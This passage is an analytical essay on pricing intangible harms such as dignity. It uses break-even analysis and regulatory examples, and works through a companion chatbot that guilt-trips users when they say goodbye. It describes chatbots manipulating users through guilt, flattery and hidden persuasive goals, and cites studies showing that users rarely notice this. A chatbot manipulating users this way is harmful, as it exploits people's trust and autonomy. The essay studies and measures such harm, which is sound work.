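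A description of a harm doesn't show how much protection is worth buying. Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies disclose their use of "conflict minerals", which help to fund armed groups in and around Congo. The SEC estimated that this would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year after that, but it gave no figure for the benefits. It could not tell whether disclosure would reduce the violence. A federal appeals court upheld the rule and said that weighing lives saved or rapes prevented against dollars would be an "apples-to-bricks comparison".

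Posner and Sunstein object that this gives an agency no way to decide how strict a rule should be. If a slightly stronger version had cost $50 billion, or a slightly weaker one $1 billion, a careful description of the victims would not have shown which to choose.

Opponents of pricing can still use numbers. Chen (2018), in *What's in a Number*, argues that the contrast between quantitative and qualitative analysis is misleading, because cost-benefit analysis depends on converting effects into money and adding them up. An assessor who refuses to convert harms into money can still report that a chatbot deceived 10,000 people for an average of three weeks. Such figures are often enough to choose between two versions of a product if one deceives fewer people for less time at the same cost, but not if the better version costs more.

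### Pricing people's concern

Posner and Sunstein argue that people lose welfare when others violate their moral commitments, and that willingness to pay (WTP) is the best available measure of that loss. Their example is Sam, who cares about dolphins and is unhappy when fishing nets kill them. The killing harms both the dolphins and Sam. Sam's WTP measures only the harm to Sam, and Posner and Sunstein think a cost-benefit analysis should include that harm.

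Posner and Sunstein have a good reply to Bayefsky, because they don't claim to price dignity itself. When guards humiliate a prisoner, the dollar figure would measure how much the humiliation troubles people outside the prison. Posner and Sunstein agree that sparing outsiders' feelings is not the main reason to protect a prisoner. They argue only that those feelings are real, and that an agency that ignores them will write rules that are too weak.

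But the figure then depends on how many people care. Suppose 250 million Americans would each pay 10 cents a year to stop AI systems from humiliating benefit claimants. The method adds $25 million a year to the benefits of a rule that prevents this. If the public lost interest, the $25 million would disappear, although the claimants would be no better off. An assessor who treated the $25 million as the whole value of the claimants' dignity would make a mistake that Posner and Sunstein warn against.

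Posner and Sunstein also have to decide whose feelings count, since some people would pay for racial segregation. They exclude commitments that conflict with the Constitution or statutes, and willingness to pay that rests on a factual mistake, such as a baseless fear that genetically modified food is unhealthy. They accept that a liberal might also exclude objections to other people's private conduct. These exclusions are sensible, but they rely on moral and legal judgements that no survey of willingness to pay could supply.

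Posner and Sunstein would also exclude money that people would pay out of duty rather than to avoid distress, which is a less obvious exclusion but matters more for dignity. Someone might pay on principle to protect strangers from humiliation, yet feel no distress when the protection fails. That person loses no welfare, so the money would not count. Posner and Sunstein suspect that such people are unusual, but an ordinary survey would not distinguish their $10 from $10 offered by someone who was upset.

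In 2014, Sunstein held that the right measure was what a rule's beneficiaries would pay, perhaps along with their friends and families. He thought that asking "society" what it would pay was unlikely to give credible numbers. By 2017, he and Posner wanted to count the wider public's concern as well, though they still doubted surveys of what people would pay, partly because these often cover one problem at a time.

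For AI, an assessor would need to distinguish users from the wider public. The amount users would pay to avoid being deceived measures something different from the amount the public would pay to stop companies from deceiving users. A chatbot user who also disapproves of the deception might include both amounts in one answer, and adding the results of the two surveys would then count part of the harm twice.

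### Why some people refuse any price

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument against pricing dignity in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, as a new phone can replace a broken one. Something with no equivalent, such as a person, is above all price and has dignity. On this view, a severity weight of $10 for humiliating someone is wrong even if every survey supports it, because it treats respect as an obligation a company could pay to avoid.

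Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on Kant. She argues that people value different things in different ways. They use tools, respect strangers and love their friends, and money suits only some of these attitudes. If a friend lies to you and then offers $50 to make up for it, the offer may feel like a second insult, and $500 might feel worse. Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no common scale can measure both.

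Psychologists call such exchanges taboo trade-offs and have found that people often react to them with anger. In an experiment that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for other hospital needs. They condemned him if he kept the money. Even when he saved the boy, they thought less of him if he had deliberated for a long time than if he had decided quickly. When he had to choose between two sick boys, long deliberation improved participants' opinion of him.

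The experiment helps explain why a company might avoid writing down a price for humiliation, even in a private document. It doesn't show that the director was wrong to consider what else $1 million could do, which might have included saving other patients.

Sunstein accepts that human goods differ in kind, but he denies that putting them on a monetary scale erases the differences. People spend limited amounts on their children, their safety and their own dignity without thinking that these are the same. A government that protects dignity will also spend a definite amount on it, whether or not it states a price. Anderson's supporters could answer that limiting what you spend on something is different from agreeing to sell it. A parent who can afford only $5,000 for a child's education has not named a price for giving it up.

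That answer is a stronger objection to willingness to accept than to willingness to pay. *Rationality or Rationalism?* describes an imaginary environmentalist who would accept no amount of money for the damming of the Grand Canyon, which makes the price infinite. An infinite price is useless in a risk assessment because a single humiliating message would outweigh any number of deaths that had a finite price. Two versions of a product that both humiliated someone would also have equal totals, even if one did it a thousand times as often.

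Dignity can also be at stake on both sides of a decision, and then declaring it priceless doesn't settle what to do. *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, points out that values such as dignity may be among a rule's costs as well as its benefits. For example, cameras that protect prisoners from assault can let staff watch them undress. A company that reads private conversations to check whether its chatbot manipulates people faces a similar conflict.

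If an assessment doesn't put a number on dignity, it can also end up counting dignity as zero in the total, as Carson warned about environmental harm. Bayefsky's best reply is that a specific description of the harm makes the omission harder to overlook. But a reader who wants to know whether a safeguard is worth $5 million still needs something to compare with that sum.

### Working backwards from the cost

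Break-even analysis supplies that comparison without requiring anyone to price dignity first:

Break-even value per harm = (cost − benefits already priced) ÷ number of harms prevented

The assessor then asks whether preventing one harm is worth at least that much. In the rule on toilets, the Justice Department could price the time that wheelchair users would save, but not their safety, their independence or the humiliation they would avoid. Sunstein reports what those benefits had to be worth for the rule to pay for itself:

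| Type of toilet room | Yearly cost after priced benefits | Uses per year | Break-even value per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens outwards | $32.6 million | 677 million | Just under 5 cents |
| Door opens inwards | $19.14 million | 8.7 million | $2.20 |

Almost anyone would agree that avoiding humiliation in a toilet is worth 5 cents. Whether it is worth $2 is less certain, and Sunstein warns that small units can make a large expense look trivial. An employee who uses the toilet twice a day for 300 days a year makes 600 visits, which at $2 each comes to $1,200 a year. Costs per chatbot message could mislead in the same way, so an assessor should also report the cost per person.

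Without further evidence, the final judgement may be little more than a hunch. Sunstein suggests several ways to constrain it, beginning with upper and lower bounds. If preventing one harm is worth at least $300 and the break-even value is $200, the exact price doesn't matter.

He also recommends comparing the harm with ones that agencies have already priced. His list includes about $9 million for a death, $100,000 to $200,000 for a non-fatal heart attack, $21,000 for chronic lung disease and $430 for an emergency visit for asthma. Suppose a filter on an image generator costs $400,000 a year and prevents 1,000 sexual deepfakes of real people, which is $400 per deepfake. The assessor only has to decide whether being the subject of a sexual deepfake is at least about as bad as an emergency visit for asthma, and most people would probably say it is.

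The same comparison can help decide how strict to be, as long as the assessor looks at the extra cost of each step. If a basic filter costs $400,000 and prevents 1,000 deepfakes, and a stricter one costs $1.4 million and prevents 1,100, the stricter filter costs about $1,273 per deepfake prevented on average. But the upgrade adds $1 million to prevent only 100 more, or $10,000 each. The basic filter could be well worth having even if the upgrade is not.

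Sunstein applies his approach to a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The rule's costs exceeded its priced benefits by roughly $200 million. The Department of Transportation justified it partly by harms it couldn't price, such as the anguish of parents who back over their own children, but did not work out how much these would have to be worth to make up the difference. Sunstein suggests valuing a young child's life at $18 million instead of $9 million, based on research into what parents would pay, which adds $45 million in benefits. He also proposes counting $30 per car for easier parking and driving, which would add $180 million if the rule put cameras in six million cars that would otherwise lack them. Together, the two changes would close the gap.

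When nobody knows how many harms a measure will prevent, an agency can offer what Sunstein calls a conditional justification, which states what would have to be true for the measure to be worthwhile. If a monitoring tool costs $1 million and might prevent between 1,000 and a million manipulative messages, its break-even value is between $1 and $1,000 per message. That range is too wide to settle the decision, but it shows that the agency lacks evidence of how well the tool works, which a trial could provide.

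### The 2012 prison rape rule

The US government used break-even analysis on a much graver harm when it set standards to prevent sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities. The standards cover staffing, searches, training and investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *National Standards To Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012), full nationwide compliance would cost $468.5 million a year. The department estimated that more than 209,400 people had suffered sexual abuse in these facilities in 2008.

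The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) put a price on much of the suffering caused by sexual abuse in custody. It valued the most serious category of abuse in two ways. Studies of what the public would pay to prevent rape gave about $310,000 per adult victim. Estimates of victim compensation, based partly on medical costs but mainly on jury verdicts, gave $480,000 per adult and $675,000 per juvenile. Less serious abuse was assigned lower values.

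The department then turned the break-even formula around, using these prices to find how many fewer victims there would have to be each year:

| Facilities | Yearly cost | Victims in 2008 | Fewer victims needed | Share of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $64.9 million | 89,688 | 282 | 0.3% |
| Jails | $163.4 million | 109,181 | 686 | 0.6% |
| Juvenile facilities | $131.9 million | 10,553 | 266 | 2.5% |
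| Police lockups | $95.5 million | Unknown | 385 | Unknown |
| Community facilities | $12.8 million | Unknown | 52 | Unknown |
| All | $468.5 million | 209,422 (known) | 1,671 | 0.8% |

Dividing the total cost by the break-even number of 1,671 victims a year gives about $280,000 per victim, averaged over all kinds of abuse. Jury verdicts are an unreliable source for such a figure, but the conclusion hardly depends on the exact amount. If the true value were only a tenth as high, the standards would need to spare about 16,700 people a year from abuse to break even, or 8% of the known victims. Other ways of valuing abuse and estimating how common it was gave break-even points between 1,667 and 2,329 victims.

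The Department of Justice left equity, fairness and human dignity out of these prices. It argued that including them would lower the break-even point, perhaps significantly, so it could count dignity in favour of the rule without saying how much it was worth. This argument worked only because the priced benefits already seemed sufficient. If the standards had needed to prevent half of all abuse to break even, the department would have had to say much more about dignity.

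Sunstein approves of the general method but thinks the department should have explained why the standards would prevent at least 1,671 cases. The department said only that it was reasonable to expect this. Official reports may not show whether it was right. The department noted that prisoners who trust the system more will report more abuse. A company that makes it easier to complain about its chatbot could likewise see complaints rise while the harm falls.

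The people surveyed had been thinking of rape outside prison, and some might have offered less to protect prisoners. The department refused to lower its figure to account for this. Posner and Sunstein find the refusal appealing but ask why, if surveys are the right tool, regulators should ignore such differences. They add that a lower value for prisoners would face a constitutional challenge. Asking prisoners what they would pay would not have solved the problem, because most have little money. The department's figure therefore already included a judgement about dignity, that a prisoner's suffering counts as much as anyone else's.

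### When a flat ban is better

Some philosophers treat rights as side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do whatever the benefits. Sunstein accepts that this view may be correct for torture. He finds the view unhelpful for the prison and toilet rules, where protecting people costs money and someone has to decide how much to spend.

A government can always refrain from torturing people, but it can't prevent every assault in every prison, and each further reduction costs more. AI companies are in a similar position. A company can refrain from designing a chatbot to pose as a human nurse, so an absolute ban on that is workable. But it can't guarantee that no patient will ever mistake the chatbot for a nurse, and break-even analysis can help it decide how much to spend on reducing those mistakes.

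A ban is most useful where companies would treat a price on indignity as a fee for causing it. If a company values each humiliation of a user at $10 and earns $12 from it, humiliating users passes a cost-benefit test. The company also chooses the $10 figure and benefits from keeping it low. A ban removes both problems, and it prevents little of value if the conduct has hardly any legitimate use, as with sexual deepfakes made without consent.

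A ban can do harm when the conduct it forbids also has good uses. A rule that chatbots must never try to keep a user from leaving would stop guilt trips, but it would also stop a chatbot from urging a suicidal user to stay until help arrived. Exceptions can deal with cases that lawmakers foresee, but they make the rule longer and lead to more disputes about what it covers.

A ban can also imply an unstated exchange rate between harms. Suppose lawmakers prohibit chatbots from expressing affection, which prevents 1,000 cases of emotional dependence a year but deprives 100,000 lonely people of a source of comfort. If the lawmakers think the ban does more good than harm, they are treating one case of dependence as at least as bad as 100 people losing that comfort.

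## Testing the methods on one AI case

Suppose a companion app has a million users, and its chatbot sometimes tries to make them feel guilty when they leave. The company wants to know how much harm this does in a year and whether a fix is worth paying for. Depending on the method, an assessor could put the yearly harm at $3 million or $5 billion.

### Exposure and cost

No study supplies all the figures for such an app, so this example combines published rates with assumptions. Each user has 200 conversations a year (an assumption), and 12% of them include a goodbye, close to the lower rates that De Freitas and colleagues found. That makes 24 goodbyes per user each year. In their audit, five of the six apps used manipulative farewells. Those five apps sent 1,000 replies to goodbyes, and about 207 used one of the two tactics closest to guilt, either suggesting that the user was leaving too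 soon or implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. At that rate, each user receives about five guilt trips a year, and the app sends five million.

The true number could be much lower or higher. If only the replies about hurting the chatbot count as guilt, the total is 1.9 million. If users say goodbye as often as they did on Cleverbot, it is 9.6 million.

We also assume that retraining the chatbot and checking its farewells would cost $500,000 a year and prevent four million of the five million messages. We compare British and American figures at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

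### Five values for the same messages

The court band method takes the lowest award for injured feelings in British discrimination cases, £1,300 ($1,690), and applies it to every user, for a total of $1.7 billion. Discrimination law would not cover these guilt trips, so the assessor uses the figure only by analogy.

**Statutory sum.** Oregon has legislated on almost exactly this conduct. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers users who an operator knows or has reason to believe are minors. When such a user wants to end a conversation, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from responding with "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" or otherwise trying to make the user feel guilty. Anyone who suffers a financial loss or other "injury in fact" from a violation can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever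 is higher. The law takes effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares it with eleven other state laws on companion chatbots.

*Oregon SB 1546 the first chatbot law with real teeth*, by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the statute does not define "violation". If every user were a minor in Oregon who could prove an injury, the company would owe $1 billion if violations were counted per user and $5 billion if they were counted per message. The rule on guilt trips does not apply to adult users.

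**Survey price.** No published survey appears to have put a price on avoiding a guilt-tripping goodbye. The closest substitute may be Zou's estimate that people would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers, because those also involve a company influencing what a chatbot tells its users. That comes to $77.52 per user per year, or $78 million in total. With Zou's values for the other two protections, the total would be $36 million or $134 million.

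**Wellbeing weight.** At the UK government's rate, a one-point drop in life satisfaction lasting 20 minutes is valued at 49p, or 64 cents. If every guilt trip caused such a drop, the yearly harm would be $3.2 million. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people stayed an extra 26 seconds after reading "I exist solely for you." If the drop lasted only that long, the yearly harm would be about $70,000.

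Spending $500,000 to prevent four million guilt-tripping messages works out to 12.5 cents per message. The fix is worthwhile if the average message does at least that much harm. At the break-even point, all five million messages would do $625,000 of harm.

| Method | Figure applied | Yearly total | Per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court band | $1,690 per user | $1.7 billion | $338 |
| Statutory sum | $1,000 per user or per message | $1 billion or $5 billion | $200 or $1,000 |
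| Survey price | $6.46 per user per month | $78 million | $15.50 |
| Wellbeing weight | One point for 20 minutes | $3.2 million | 64 cents |
| Break-even | $500,000 to prevent four million messages | $0.6 million needed | 12.5 cents |

### Why the totals are so far apart

Much of the gap comes from giving every user an award meant for someone who brings a claim and proves an injury. If only 1 user in 1,000 were hurt as badly as a typical claimant in the lowest band, the court figure would fall from $1.7 billion to $1.7 million, which is less than the wellbeing figure.

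Awards also serve to vindicate claimants and deter companies. Suppose Oregon's legislators wanted companies to pay for all the harm they cause but expected only 1 violation in 1,000 to reach court. A payment of $1,000 would then correspond to $1 of harm per violation, and five million violations would cause $5 million of harm instead of $5 billion. The law doesn't state how the legislators chose the amount, so an assessor can't reliably remove the part meant for deterrence.

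For this reason, the $1,000 belongs in the company's estimate of its legal costs, not its estimate of harm. Otherwise an amendment like Illinois's, which cut one man's potential claim by a factor of 1,500, would look like an improvement in how people felt.

The survey figure depends on a monthly price, and people might offer the same price however many guilt trips they receive. $77.52 comes to $15.50 per message if someone receives five a year, but only $1.55 if they receive fifty. The result could also change greatly if the survey asked how much money people would accept instead of how much they would pay. If the sixteenfold gap that Winegar and Sunstein found for data privacy applied here, the survey total would be $1.2 billion, close to the legal figures.

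The wellbeing figure is low because it covers only a feeling, for as long as the feeling lasts. It does not include the wrong of pressuring someone to stay.

### Five tests

A severity weight for this case should measure the right harm, and different raters should arrive at similar values. It should also be available before release, add up sensibly over millions of messages, and be hard for a developer to manipulate. None of the methods does well on all five criteria.

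| Method | Same harm? | Do raters agree? | Usable before release? | Adds up over small harms? | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court band | Distress and the wrong together, from other settings | More on order than on sums | Yes | No, because of the minimum award | Pick a mild comparison case |
| Statutory sum | Same conduct, but the sum also deters | Fixed sum, disputed unit | Yes | Only once someone defines the unit | Avoid learning users' ages |
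| Survey price | Only if the survey describes it | Answers vary widely | Yes | Poorly, because answers ignore size | Survey only loyal users |
| Wellbeing weight | Felt distress only | Standard scale, but nobody has measured the drop | Only after trials with people | Yes, by assumption | Switch to tactics people don't notice |
| Break-even | Whatever has no price yet | They need only agree whether the harm exceeds the threshold | Yes, with an estimate of what the fix prevents | Yes | Overstate the cost of the fix |

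Raters must also agree on what to count before they can agree on its weight. Guilt-tripping farewells are easier to identify than most manipulation. Agreement between De Freitas and colleagues' two coders was at least 0.91 for every app, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), two researchers looked for a much wider range of tactics in 100 chatbot replies, and their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49 on a similar scale. A language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. An assessor can therefore trust a count of guilt-tripping farewells more than a count of all "manipulative messages".

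Before release, the company could use test conversations to estimate the number of messages, and look up a court band or statutory sum. A wellbeing weight would require trials with people. A short trial could measure guilt just after a message, but not what happens to a lonely user over a year.

A developer could inflate the break-even figure by adding lost revenue to the cost of the fix. If shorter conversations cost the company $2 million a year in advertising revenue, the break-even value rises from 12.5 cents to 62.5 cents per message. But that revenue comes from keeping people in conversations they had tried to leave. If it counted as a cost, the fix would look worse the more money the manipulation made.

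The company could also replace the guilt messages with the "one more thing" message, which kept people longer in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments but provoked no measurable backlash. At five million messages a year, the extra time users spent in the app would rise from about 36,000 hours to 114,000, yet a measure based on guilt, anger or complaints would show an improvement. The replacement might also work on new users, because in another experiment with 1,160 adults it kept people just as long after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

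### Whether people notice

Several of the methods rely on people knowing what a chatbot did to them, and experiments suggest they often don't. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a study of 150 Americans who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten points in the conversation, the researchers had the chatbot use a "dark pattern", a design trick that steers people's choices. For example, it warmly praised one hotel even though a nearby one was cheaper and had better ratings.

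Participants could flag any message they thought contained such a trick, but 80% flagged none of the ten. Those who received no help followed the chatbot's lead in 71.7% of the steered choices, and half of them chose the worse hotel. Some may have noticed a trick without flagging it, and some would have made the same choices anyway. But the rate was only 53.7% in another group that received brief warnings they could dismiss, which suggests that the tricks had been influencing people. The warnings didn't make participants flag significantly more messages, so a rise or fall in reports may be a poor measure of a chatbot's influence.

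The DISARM study found a similar gap between influence and suspicion. Its 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had a harmful goal, such as pushing them towards risky investments. Those who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief it was promoting, yet rated their trust in its good intentions at 5.0 out of 7. A second group, which saw labels pointing out manipulative tactics during the conversation, moved only 3.3 points and rated their trust at 3.5. The study had no group with an honest chatbot, so ordinary argument may explain part of the 15.3-point shift. The labels may also have made people dismiss sound arguments along with bad ones.

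*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports the share of participants who mentioned signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive. The shares were 8.1%, 13.2% and 28.9% in three groups with a manipulative AI agent. The agent in the 28.9% group had extra manipulation strategies, so heavier manipulation may be easier to spot.

Guilt-tripping is probably one of the more noticeable tactics. When De Freitas and colleagues showed people the "I exist solely for you" message, their intention to quit the app averaged 70 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye. But in the 2025 study, guilt trips made up only 5.1% of the tactics that agents used on emotional decisions, while attempts to please the user made up 45.8%. Asking users how they felt may therefore work reasonably well for this app's guilt trips and badly for its flattery.

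### When manipulation changes the price

A survey has another problem if the chatbot has already changed what its users want. Suppose a user would have paid $6 a month at sign-up for a version without guilt trips. After six months of hearing that the chatbot needs them, the user takes the pleas as affection and would pay only $1. Then the user reads an explanation of why the company benefits from such messages and offers $10. If everyone answered the same way, the estimated yearly harm would be $72 million, $12 million or $120 million, depending on when the researcher asked.

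The DISARM experiment shows that this kind of reversal can happen quickly. Participants rated the same chatbot advice before and after learning about the chatbot's hidden goal. Ratings fell whether or not people had seen labels, but on three of five measures they fell further among those who had seen none. Participants' confidence in the belief they had discussed rose by about 11 points out of 100 with or without labels, so their certainty would not have indicated how they would later judge the advice.

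Manipulation could also make people less wary. In Zou's survey, the users most concerned about how companies use their data valued keeping their conversations out of AI training at nearly $7 a month, compared with an average of $2.97. If a chatbot persuaded its users to worry less, the survey would record less harm even though nothing else had improved.

Telling people about the manipulation before asking them for a price does not fully solve the problem. In the DISARM study, trust in AI assistants generally fell after the researchers revealed the truth, so a price given at that point may include shock or a wider distrust of AI.

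People who have never used the app are free of its influence, but they may have little interest in it. Erlei and colleagues found that people who had chosen an AI-personalised basket bid 17.7 coins for a privacy label, while people who had declined one bid 13.6. A researcher could instead put the same question to new users, long-term users, and long-term users who have read about the tactic, and publish all three prices. Differences between the prices would not always be signs of damage, because someone may come to value a companion for good reasons that were hard to foresee at sign-up.

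### The cases that reach a court

Court awards avoid the problem of hypothetical prices, but they come from a small and unusual set of injuries. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) compared 559 US federal court opinions involving AI with the AI Incident Database. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up about 15% of incidents, but only 22 opinions (4%) concerned similar topics. Another 135 opinions concerned intellectual property, which hardly appears among the incidents. Only 38 concerned harmful conduct, the category that includes emotional distress.

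The comparison is rough because the two sources classify harms differently, and the search would have missed opinions that used only words such as "algorithm". But Yu and colleagues give reasons why courts would seldom hear about slight harms. A judge may dismiss a case for lack of standing, a contract may require private arbitration, and injuries that differ from person to person are hard to combine in a class action. Any of these could keep a dispute about guilt trips out of court.

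Compensation is rare even for AI incidents serious enough to be recorded. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found it in 65 recorded incidents, about 6% of the total. In one, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 because its autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. The award puts a monetary value on an intangible harm caused by an automated system, but it is a poor model for a private guilt trip because the harm was public.

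This selection can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the guilt trips do $1 of harm to each of 990,000 users, $50 to each of 9,900, and $20,000 to each of 100 people who were already in crisis. The total is about $3.5 million. If only people in crisis sue, the awards will be around $20,000, and applying that sum to all users gives $20 billion. Yet those 100 people account for 57% of the true total, so an assessor who ignored them as exceptional would miss most of the harm. The assessor needs to count and weight them separately.

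### Adding up slight harms

For everyone else, the total depends on very small amounts. With five million messages, an error of one cent in the severity weight changes the total by $50,000. One reason Akbulut and colleagues give for studying effects that fall short of "significant harm" is that slight harms to individuals could become large-scale harm to society.

Repetition can also change the total harm. Suppose that users get used to guilt trips, and each one upsets them 20% less than the one before. Five messages are then as bad as 3.4 first-time guilt trips, and 75 are as bad as 5, so a heavy user who receives 15 times as many messages suffers only 1.5 times as much. But if each message is 20% worse than the last, perhaps because the user is becoming more attached, five are as bad as 7.4. De Freitas and colleagues list the effects of repeated exposure as a question for future research,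 so an assessor should calculate the total under more than one assumption.

Concentrating the messages on fewer users lowers the total harm if people get used to them and raises it if people become more sensitive. A report should therefore include the number of users at each level of exposure as well as the average.

### Counting each injury once

An assessor who adds process harm to the distress and losses that follow risks double counting, because the weight for one may already include another. For example, a British award for injured feelings already covers distress, so adding a wellbeing loss for the same distress counts it twice. A survey price may include whatever the participant had in mind, from annoyance to a fear of addiction.

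A survey could separate these parts by describing different versions of the same event. One group of participants would put a monetary value on avoiding a guilt trip that doesn't upset the user, and another group on avoiding one that does. If the average values were 10 cents and 30 cents, the process harm would be worth 10 cents and the distress would add 20 cents.

If the app sends five million guilt trips and 500,000 of them upset someone, the total is $600,000, with $500,000 for process harm and $100,000 for distress. An assessor who applied the full 30 cents to every message would get $1.5 million. Adding another 20 cents for each upset user would count that distress twice.

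The separation may not be perfect, because participants might find it hard to imagine manipulation that causes no distress. But it lets readers who reject the idea of process harm set the 10 cents to zero and keep the rest of the estimate.

### What a usable report would contain

The company's report should list each harm separately, with its own count and range of weights, so that readers can apply their own weights. Akbulut and colleagues favour a detailed profile of a model's manipulation over "uninterpretable singular numerical scores". Giudici and colleagues likewise start from a list of harm categories, severity ratings and frequencies.

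The table shows how this could look for the app. The number of messages comes from the calculation above, and the extra time from De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The other counts are invented. The weight for depression uses the UK government's value for a year of mild depression.

| Harm | Yearly count | Range of weights | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a guilt trip | 5 million messages | 0 to 10 cents | $0 to $500,000 |
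| Feeling upset by it | 500,000 occasions | 1.4 to 64 cents | $7,000 to $320,000 |
| Extra time after saying goodbye | 36,000 hours | $0 to $15 an hour | $0 to $540,000 |
| A year of mild depression | 0 to 100 users | $13,200 | $0 to $1.3 million |

The report should state who or what classified the conversations for each count and how well different raters agreed. It should count each tactic separately, so that replacing guilt with "one more thing" doesn't look like a reduction in manipulation. Showing expected harm with and without the fix would also help. In a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts similarly estimated each risk without further measures and with cost-effective ones.

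The fix would prevent 80% of the messages. If the other harms fall in proportion, it would prevent between about $5,500 and $2.1 million of harm a year. Using the low and high estimates of the number of messages as well, and scaling the other counts to match, widens the range to between $2,100 and $4.1 million. That range is too wide to serve as a measurement, but it may still be enough to decide:

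| Yearly cost of a fix that prevents 80% | At the lowest estimate | At the highest estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Worth it | Worth it | Go ahead |
| $500,000 | Not worth it | Worth it | Depends on the weights and counts |
| $5 million | Not worth it | Not worth it | Look for a cheaper fix |

If a small edit to the chatbot's instructions worked as well as retraining, the company could make it without deciding what dollar value to put on a guilt trip. For the $500,000 fix, the report should identify which uncertainty matters most. Process harm alone would not justify the cost, because even the top weight of 10 cents is below the break-even value of 12.5 cents. Preventing 38 year-long cases of mild depression would justify it on its own. The company would therefore learn more by finding out whether its guilt trips make a few dozen users depressed than by refining the value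 it puts on a moment's guilt.

From 2027, the law will require the company to take reasonable measures against guilt-tripping minors in Oregon, whatever the total in its report.
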